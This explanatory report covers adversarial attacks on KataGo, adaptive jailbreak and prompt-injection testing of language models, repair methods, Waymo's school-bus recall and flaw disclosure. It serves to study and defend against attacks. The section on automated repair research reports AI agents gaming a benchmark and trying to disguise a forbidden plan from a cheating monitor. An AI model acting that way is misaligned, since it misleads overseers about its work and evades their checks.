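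Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could evaluate 26,000 variations within a 20-second time limit in a 2026 exhibition match. At that speed, ten million visits would take over two hours, if a variation is the same as a visit. Few users would wait that long for one move, and even with that much search, KataGo would still lose most of its games to this adversary.

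### Training on rings

In mid-December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's developer, changed its training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack already under way. KataGo played both sides from there and learned from the results. The other games preserved its strength in ordinary play. Wu later added ring positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

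The network learned slowly, and Wu explained in RobertJasiek's thread that most of the early improvement was in positions only a few moves before the capture. KataGo's network learns partly from its own searches, so it first has to recognize a doomed ring just before the capture. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then detect the danger, and the network can learn from those. Wu expected successive networks to recognize the danger earlier and earlier. In the meantime, an attacker could still win by making the ring impossible to save long before capturing it.

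By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired networks for 1,155 V100-days (days of computing on one V100 processor), about half as long as its original training. After this training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

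Raising the win rate by a given amount took more computation than it had against the unrepaired KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore thought that a lot more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo too computationally demanding to exploit.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues tested this idea on the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had received more than twice as much training on rings. They started one adversary from an early version of the cyclic adversary that hadn't yet learned to attack rings, hoping it would explore other strategies. It did, and after using 6% as much computation as KataGo's training, it won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits. They estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

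In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from capturing one in return. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would gain KataGo nothing. A person can avoid the trap by connecting the stones.

Training on rings doesn't seem to have caused this flaw, which the earlier searches had missed. When Tseng and colleagues reported it, Wu examined older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions.

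The researchers also trained a cyclic adversary against the same network. It won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original, it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect the repair left fewer ways to attack, so the adversary had to specialize.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, this cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, with no wins in 200 games. A developer who replayed only known attacks would have concluded that the repair had worked.

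Tseng and colleagues instead trained another adversary against the May network. After 293 V100-days of further training, it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It built larger, longer rings than its predecessors. It also won 35% of its games at 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network, so the February repair hadn't created this weakness either.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

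KataGo's official training devotes only a tiny share of its games to attacks, because Wu also wants to keep improving its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues tried a much more intensive method called iterated adversarial training. They began with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary stops improving.
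2. Train the adversary against the improved KataGo.

In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it generally kept its defences against earlier adversaries. But the network itself had not fully learned to avoid the attacks, and search was still correcting many of its mistakes. In the ninth round, KataGo won about 97% of its training games against the latest adversary at 300 visits, but only 74% at 8 visits.

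Tseng and colleagues then attacked the final version with the ninth adversary, which they trained for longer than its predecessors. They also trained two new adversaries without games against any of the intermediate versions, as an outside attacker would have to. The table shows how often each adversary won, by the number of visits KataGo used.

| Adversary | Training, including earlier versions | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
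|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 7,337 V100-days | – | 59% | 42% |
| "Atari" adversary | 1,401 V100-days | 81% | 4% | – |
| "Stall" adversary | 2,434 V100-days | 91% | 5% | – |

Training the ninth adversary took 26% as much computation as training its victim, counting all the earlier rounds towards the victim's total. The atari adversary took only about 5%.

All of these adversaries attack rings. The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning KataGo could capture them on its next move, and finally threatens to cut the ring in two. KataGo should capture one of the exposed stones, but it connects the ring instead, which fills its own last liberty and lets the adversary capture the whole ring. The stall adversary is named for passing on its first few turns.

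These variations are minor to a person. Someone who can defend against one ring attack can almost certainly defend against the others, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. KataGo, however, had to learn to defend against each variation largely from scratch.

The final version was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues argue that strength and safety don't fundamentally conflict in Go, because the correct move is also the safe one. They had accepted some loss of strength to concentrate on the attacks, and had switched off several features of KataGo's usual training to simplify the experiment.

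### What the repairs achieved

Stopping known attacks took much less compute than finding them. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 V100-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who wants to find attacks before outsiders do needs compute for both. The developer also has to stop every attack, since an attacker needs only one that works.

The evidence that new attacks took more compute than earlier ones is mixed. The next table lists the cyclic adversaries trained against KataGo's official networks and their win rates at 4,096 visits.

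| Target | Time spent training on rings | Additional training for the adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 network | None | 2,223 V100-days, from scratch | 97% |
| May 2023 network | 5 months | 1,155 V100-days | 47% |
| December 2023 network | 1 year | 1,098 V100-days | 65% |
| May 2024 network | 1.4 years | 293 V100-days | 75% |

The first repair clearly made the attack harder, since 50% more training produced only half the win rate. After that, the amount of training needed for a successful new attack didn't rise. The last adversary needed the least training and won more often than the two before it. Each of these later adversaries started from one that could already attack rings, so it didn't have to discover the method from scratch. Luck probably mattered too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the 1,098-day run was slow because of its long curriculum and because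 it happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve.

Iterated training did better against attackers without access to the intermediate versions. Neither new adversary won more than 5% of its games at 4,096 visits, and both had stopped improving. The final version was still exploitable at that setting, as the ninth adversary shows, but an outsider would have needed a better search to discover this.

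### Why does the flaw keep coming back?

One explanation is that KataGo's network learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which goes wrong when the group closes into a ring. Wu based this partly on experiments that tested how far information could travel in small networks. When a large group was safe because of a feature at one end, the networks predicted that nearby stones would survive, but no longer recognized distant stones in the same group as definitely safe. Wu has said that this explanation of what KataGo's network does is definitely not proven.

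Tseng and colleagues' vision-transformer program has the same problem, though it doesn't rely on local connections as KataGo's convolutional network does. This suggests that those connections aren't the cause. The program was trained only on games against itself, so it couldn't have copied KataGo's mistakes. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, at 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

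A version of the original cyclic adversary, trained for a further 409 V100-days, beat the transformer program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. The flaw therefore doesn't require convolution, but it could still come from networks learning local shortcuts, because a transformer can learn those too. The program was small, with only 563 V100-days of training, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the flaw. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines convolution with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust than a similarly sized convolutional network but still misjudged some rings.

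In the comments on *Beyond the board*, an online summary of this research, a reader who had blamed convolution withdrew that view and suggested that the gift and atari attacks might delay the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to detect. This suggestion is consistent with both attacks weakening as KataGo searches more. The atari adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The suggestion fits the original cyclic attack less well, because that attack still won 72% of games at ten million visits.

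Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so training rarely rewards it for building a ring or learning to capture one. Every program known to have the flaw, including the transformer, learned in broadly this way. But no one has trained a comparably strong Go program by a very different method and attacked it, so the cause could also be something more general about neural networks.

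Self-play can explain why KataGo lacked experience with rings, but not why it generalized so poorly once it had some. Wang and colleagues found a clue by comparing the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a small part of the 26th. Training on rings changed the same part of the network in a similar way. The training therefore seems to have affected how KataGo processes rings, not just which moves it had memorized, but the change apparently doesn't cover every kind of ring.

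### Proposed remedies

KataGo may have seen too few attacks. It needs little compute to learn to stop each one, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection might make it fully robust. Nine rounds weren't enough, but they were a weak test. All nine adversaries descended from the same one, and several of the later ones barely worked against KataGo at 16 visits or more, so KataGo had little to learn from them. The main obstacle is the compute needed to find new attacks. One proposed way to reduce it is to disturb the network's internal activations during training, instead of searching for complete games that have the same effect.

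Instead of ordinary self-play, a developer could train a population of players that look for each other's weaknesses, or use a method designed to approach optimal play directly. Researchers have used the second approach for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger tree of possible games than Go's. Their success shows that the method can handle a large game, but not that a Go program trained this way would resist a dedicated adversary.

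A developer could also update the program while someone is attacking it, which would make it harder for an adversary to practise for months against a fixed target. This defence suits an online service much better than a program like KataGo, because an attacker can download a copy of KataGo and keep it unchanged.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's public training run has continued. Its website lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and volunteers have contributed more than 93 million training games in total. Later in 2026, KataGo released transformer-based networks. According to *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, these networks misread complicated fights less often.

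Better analysis of ordinary fights doesn't show that the cyclic flaw is gone. The website's update log has no entry about cyclic attacks, and its strength ratings come from games between KataGo networks, none of which was trained to exploit another. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because running them would have required extra work on their software. There seems to be no published search for attacks on the 2025 or 2026 networks. The transformer experiment gives no reason to assume that a new design is safe, but the new networks differ too much from the old ones for the old win rates to apply.

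A match in July 2026 shows how much strength in ordinary play differs from resistance to attacks. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he spent months studying KataGo and won the deciding game with calm, territorial play. He still wasn't confident of winning consistently with that head start. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a much weaker player, gave an earlier KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and beat it using the cyclic attack.

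### Fixed and adaptive tests of language models

Developers of language models also train on known attacks. In 2025, Google reported that it had fine-tuned Gemini on prompt injections generated by its own automated attacks. This made Gemini more resistant, even to attacks that adapted to the fine-tuned model, but not immune. Google recommended using other protections alongside the training.

Testing against a fixed list of attacks would exaggerate the benefit of such training. In another 2025 study, researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each defence. Most of the defences failed, although most had done very well in their original tests. The KataGo experiments had the same result, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to Go.

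An imperfect defence can still do well in an adaptive test. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes AdvGame, which trains an attacker model and a defender model together, much like iterated training in Go. The researchers then ran several attacks directly against the finished defender. PAIR and TAP write and revise readable prompts, while GCG searches for a string of characters that need not make sense. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

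| Attack | Original model | Trained with an earlier method | Trained with AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement is largest for readable prompts, which the training focused on. Against GCG, AdvGame did slightly worse than the earlier method, and a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The researchers did not train an attacking model further against the finished defender in any of these tests, whereas Tseng and colleagues did so with their adversaries, so a stronger search might find more successful attacks.

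*AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that read untrusted text. It rewrites prompt injections until they get past the agent's defence. If a developer trains a detector on these injections, the benchmark searches for new ones that get past that detector. The attacker can therefore always adapt to the latest defence, which makes it hard for any defence that tries to recognize malicious text to succeed.

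The defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an agent may get the information it passes to its tools, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. For example, an agent paying a bill might be allowed to take the account number only from the user's saved contacts. A malicious email then can't redirect the payment, even if the model treats it as genuine. KataGo's passing rule worked for a similar reason. It limited what the program could do, however badly the network evaluated the position. Such restrictions protect only the actions they cover and may also block useful ones.

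### Searching again after every patch

Replaying old attacks shows whether an old exploit has returned, but only a new search against the patched system can show how easily an attacker could get around the patch.

The result of that search depends on how hard the tester tried. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring a policy's robustness by the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it at a chosen rate. Nobody can calculate this minimum, since it covers every possible attack. An attack that succeeds after 1,000 V100-days shows that the minimum is no higher than 1,000. If the attack fails, the minimum could still be below 1,000, because a better search might have succeeded sooner.

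In the nine rounds with KataGo, for example, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against the versions they had trained on, which made those versions look robust. The ninth adversary later beat all three versions. An adversary's progress can also be sudden, as it was for the original cyclic adversary, so a tester who stops early may miss an attack.

A claim that a patch works should state the attack budget, meaning the resources the tester used to try to break it. For a Go program, this includes the adversary's training time, its access to the victim, the adversary it started from and the number of visits the victim used. For example, a report could state that two new adversaries, trained for up to 2,434 V100-days, won at most 5% of games at 4,096 visits. This is much more informative than "no attack succeeded", and it remains true after a third adversary, trained three times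 as long, wins 59%.

For a language model, the budget might be the number of queries, the cost of running the attacker and the hours human experts spent. FAR.AI's leaderboard similarly lists the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

Starting searches from different places also helps. The most effective attacks at high visit counts came from adversaries that had already learned to attack rings, but a tester who started only from those might never have found the gift attack, which came from an adversary that hadn't. The search should also cover the settings people use, since an attack that wins 91% of games at 512 visits may win only 5% at 4,096.

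Finally, the tester has to check how the new adversary is winning. During training, the gift adversary learned to drag games out until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of its games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues worried that it was winning positions it would have lost if play had continued, so they began counting such games as losses and later increased the penalty. The adversary stopped stalling and later found the gift attack.

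## How are flaws reported and repaired in deployed systems?

KataGo's developer could spend months retraining the program while people kept playing it, because losing a game of Go does little harm. A company that runs a chatbot or a fleet of driverless cars has less time, because people may get hurt while its engineers look for a fix. The company also may not know about the flaw until an outsider reports it.

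### From a report to a repair

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that reads its customers' email and pays their bills. A researcher reports that hidden text in an invoice got the assistant to pay the wrong account in 3 of 10 attempts. The table shows how the company should handle the report and what evidence it should have before treating each step as finished.

| Step | What the company does | Evidence that closes the step |
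|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Puts a named person in charge and replies to the researcher | The exact invoice, settings and software version |
| Reproduction | Runs the invoice many times on that version | A measured success rate, with the wrong payments visible in the logs |
| Search for variants | Changes the wording, file type and task, and runs an automated attacker | A description of which changes matter, and a list of other products that share the flaw |
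| Temporary limit | Makes customers confirm any payment to a new account | The known attacks fail on the live system |
| Lasting repair | Restricts where the assistant can get account numbers, or retrains the model | A new search against the repaired system fails, with a stated attack budget |
| Regression test | Adds the attacks and some ordinary invoices to the tests for every future version | The attacks still fail, and the assistant still pays ordinary bills |
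| Release | Updates the system in stages | Every running copy has the new version |
| Watching for recurrence | Checks payments for signs of the same failure | Enough use without a recurrence to put a low limit on its rate |

These steps can overlap. The company shouldn't wait for the search for variants to finish before it makes customers confirm payments.

Some reports don't describe a flaw, since machine-learning systems are expected to make some mistakes, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. A developer learns very little from one spam message that gets past a filter, but an easy way to get any message past it is worth reporting. They propose that the developer first check that the submitted inputs produce the reported outputs, then decide whether this behaviour conflicts with the system's stated purpose and limits.

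Reproducing a failure can take many attempts. If an attack works 5% of the time, the company needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The company may also have updated the model since the researcher tested it. Users of an online service often can't tell which version they are using, so the company has to keep old versions if it wants to check old reports.

After the repair, a short run of failed attacks could still be due to chance. If the invoice attack now fails ten times in a row, the company can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 26%. By the 3/n rule, lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, and the limit would still apply only to the invoices tested. Cattell and colleagues also recommend that developers keep the evidence from each accepted report and periodically use it to retest the system, since a flaw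 absent from one version may return in the next.

### Comparing the repairs

Developers can choose between several types of repair, which differ in how fast they are, what they cover and what else they change.

| Repair | Speed | Coverage | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier, which checks requests | Fast, since the main model stays the same | Attacks that resemble its training examples | Blocks some harmless requests |
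| Output classifier, which checks answers | Fast, for the same reason | Harmful answers however the attacker asked for them, unless the answer is in disguise | Blocks some harmless answers, and may delay all of them |
| Narrower permissions | Often immediate | Every attack that needs the removed permission | Users lose a function |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Fast, if the old version still works with everything else | Only flaws that came with the update | Loses the update's improvements, including its repairs |
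| Retraining | Slow | Can change the behaviour itself, but new variants often get through | May weaken other abilities |

A rollback wouldn't have protected KataGo from the gift attack, for example, because its older networks misjudged the same positions.

Restricting what a system is allowed to do is a good temporary measure because the developer doesn't have to understand the flaw first. In 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo found that its cars might enter a closed motorway construction zone and keep driving at speed. It restricted motorway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid these zones, according to a recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Another 2026 recall concerned cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*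 (2026), all the affected cars had received an interim remedy.

### Rapid response

A classifier can also learn from attacks as they appear. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the assumption that somebody will eventually get past any fixed defence, so they measure how well a defence adapts after it has seen a few attacks. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer discovers a successful jailbreak, possibly after the model has already answered.
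2. A language model summarizes how the jailbreak works and writes similar ones for other harmful requests. The researchers had it make 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak.
3. The developer trains a filter on the observed jailbreaks, the generated ones and a set of harmless requests.
4. The developer measures how many new attacks get past the filter and how many harmless requests it refuses.

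The researchers tried six types of jailbreak, such as writing a request in code or steering a long conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. They tested the filters on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions. For instance, a filter that had been shown requests in two simple codes was also tested on requests in Morse code.

The best filter was Llama Guard 2, a small language model that the researchers trained further on the jailbreaks. After one observed example of each type, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same type and 93.6% for altered versions. Most of this reduction depended on the generated jailbreaks. When the researchers trained the filter on only the observed examples, about 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used all the generated ones. A filter that matched text patterns written by a language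 model also did well against attacks of the same type, but much less well against altered ones.

The best filter refused hardly any more ordinary chatbot requests than before, because the researchers had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same. But the harmless requests in its training came from the same collection as those in the test, which Peng and colleagues suspect helped. It might refuse more harmless requests of other kinds.

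The altered attacks also weren't adaptive, because the researchers chose them in advance and didn't search for ways around the new filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may design attacks that evade it. Rapid response doesn't protect against the first successful attack. That may be acceptable if an attacker needs many answers to do serious harm, but not if one answer is enough.

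Developers have since used the same basic idea. In 2025, OpenAI described a process for its Atlas browser agent that can also start from a technique seen in real use, but OpenAI trains the agent itself instead of a separate filter. In 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier after researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, which corresponds to the easier of Peng and colleagues' two tests. To show how well such a repair generalizes, a developer should also report results for altered versions of the technique.

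### The safety margin

The new Fable 5 classifier also blocked more harmless requests. To explain why it accepts this cost, Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, mostly help attackers.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as breaking into a system to test its security, are part of many professionals' work but also useful to criminals.
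- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders.
- **Benign uses** include debugging and repairing known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two categories. The classifiers also block a large fraction of the third and some of the fourth, because they only allow requests that look clearly safe. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests the "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

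A classifier typically scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks every request above a threshold. Lowering the threshold widens the margin. The following invented numbers are for a day with 100 dangerous requests and 100,000 harmless ones.

| Safety margin | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 100 |
| Medium | 5 | 1,000 |
| Wide | 1 | 5,000 |

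Widening the margin from narrow to medium stops 15 more dangerous requests but blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 60 for each dangerous request stopped. Widening it from medium to wide stops only four more dangerous requests and blocks another 1,000 harmless ones for each. Whether a wider margin is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request does, so it makes sense to use one for a more capable model.

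A programmer whose request for help with a vulnerability is blocked may leave the flaw in place, where an attacker can use it. This problem is hard to avoid for the Fable 5 jailbreak, because the prompt was reportedly just a request to fix some code.

Changing the threshold only trades one type of error for the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes the requests, or more information about who is asking. Anthropic says it will block high-risk dual uses until it has better ways to limit them to people it knows are legitimate. A developer could also widen the margin when a report comes in and narrow it again once a better classifier is ready.

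### Automated repair research

Retraining takes longer than adjusting a classifier, partly because researchers have to come up with a training method, try it and check that it hasn't damaged the model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work for ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

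For each kind of failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and submitted the code to a monitor that checked for cheating. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

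The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.43, which is worse than 0.5 on all three. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

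The agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on a hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of failure. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits at three conversation lengths, they scored better than the original model for almost every combination of failure and length. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. This supports searching for variants before a repair, since a developer who trains against a single example may stop only that example.

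Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven kinds of failure the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore come from luck and having more attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents have better ideas.

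In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples. But it had optimized for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the early version had already received some safety training.

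Of the agents' 1,601 methods, 39 involved confirmed cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of these became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

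The approach needs a reliable way to measure the failure, so it can't help much with flaws that nobody has described yet. The benchmarks are also static. For jailbreaks, the agents optimized against three types of attack, so the results don't show how well the repaired model would resist an attacker trained to beat it. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may harm abilities the team didn't measure.

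*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general danger. Much safety research involves tasks that are hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then release a model it wrongly believed was safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures with clear tests, but that choice limits how far their results apply.

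### Waymo and the school buses

It can be hard to tell whether a repair has worked, as with Waymo's cars. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until children have finished getting on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The two features could cause this failure together even if neither was faulty on its own.

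| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known case of this behaviour |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release an urgent update |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in such incidents. NHTSA opened its investigation separately, after media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). No one had to bring in a car for the recall, because Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them.

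Waymo's update stopped its cars from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. It also changed other parts of their behaviour around school buses. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the original behaviour, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, on 5 November that updates were in place, but the district recorded five more violations by 20 November. Some of these cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. That can't explain the four later violations listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought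 the district's total to 24.

The January case had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, the car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Changing how the car weighs its priorities wouldn't prevent this failure, because the car acted on a person's wrong answer. Waymo would have to change the remote assistance procedure, or stop the car from relying on a single answer that conflicts with its sensor data.

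School Transportation News reports that Waymo had also tested two cars in a car park for four hours in early December, using seven buses that the district provided. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. A few hours of tests with staged buses can reproduce a known problem but may never produce rare combinations of traffic, light and human error.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school, until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had paused driving at those times or planned to. The pause would have been a temporary limit, like the later restriction on motorway driving. Waymo would have lost several hours of business a day, but the pause would have protected children from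 every cause of the problem, including those nobody had identified.

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its performance had improved materially since the update. The district's figures can't confirm this because they don't include how many school buses the cars encountered before and after. The district issued more than 7,000 citations to vehicles of all kinds, and only a tiny share went to Waymo. But an assistant police chief said that about 98% of those cited in the first semester weren't cited again. A citation may teach one driver to be careful, but a flaw in Waymo's software can affect the whole fleet until the company repairs it.

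NHTSA later opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The district's published total doesn't show this pattern up to mid-January, so either NHTSA counted different incidents or many more happened after that. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the inquiry also has to determine what caused the later incidents. Until it does, the evidence supports the claim that Waymo changed the behaviour it had identified, but not that the November update stopped its cars from passing school buses.

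### Where can an outsider report a flaw?

Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak often has no public record to cite and no one obliged to respond, whereas Austin's schools had cameras on every bus and a regulator to complain to. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what the main developers offered people reporting jailbreaks in August 2026.

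| Developer | How to report a jailbreak | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for biological, chemical and similar weapons | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme | The same |
| Anthropic, hacking | Open programme for Fable 5, with no NDA | Unpaid, and researchers must agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
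| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No way to describe the method, and no guarantee of a response |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | No guarantee of a response |

Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. His report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

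He and Gleave object most strongly to how much the NDAs cover. Anthropic's programme on weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from discussing even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers all findings and communications. A researcher who discovers that a jailbreak also works on another company's model may not be allowed to tell that company. Governments and the public can't learn how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Some researchers refuse to sign, which leaves them with no safe way to report what they find.

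Both have an interest in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. But anyone can check most of their claims about reporting channels against the companies' published rules.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the repair, anyone can use it, and instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the model stops giving them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but would allow researchers to describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a deadline, and to inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

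Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme is different. It says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a report lets a developer block the current attack even if removing the underlying flaw takes years. KataGo's developer soon stopped each reported attack, but after more than a year of training on rings, new attacks that used them still worked. Google therefore has a reason not to promise a quick and complete repair, but that doesn't justify having no way to receive detailed reports.

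Companies may also ignore reports for reasons they wouldn't want to make public. Legal scholars have warned that a written report could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. Admitting a jailbreak also damages a company's reputation for safety. These incentives are plausible, but they don't prove why any particular company ignored a report.

### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has long used coordinated disclosure as a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. The person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the developer and agrees to an embargo, a period in which the developer can repair it before the details become public. The embargo has a deadline so that the developer can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. In 2023, for example, Google researchers privately told OpenAI about an attack on ChatGPT and published it after 90 days.

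When a vulnerability affects several companies, somebody has to inform them all. The coordination centre CERT/CC has done this since 1988. It receives reports, works with the affected companies on repairs, arranges embargoes and publishes advisories afterwards.

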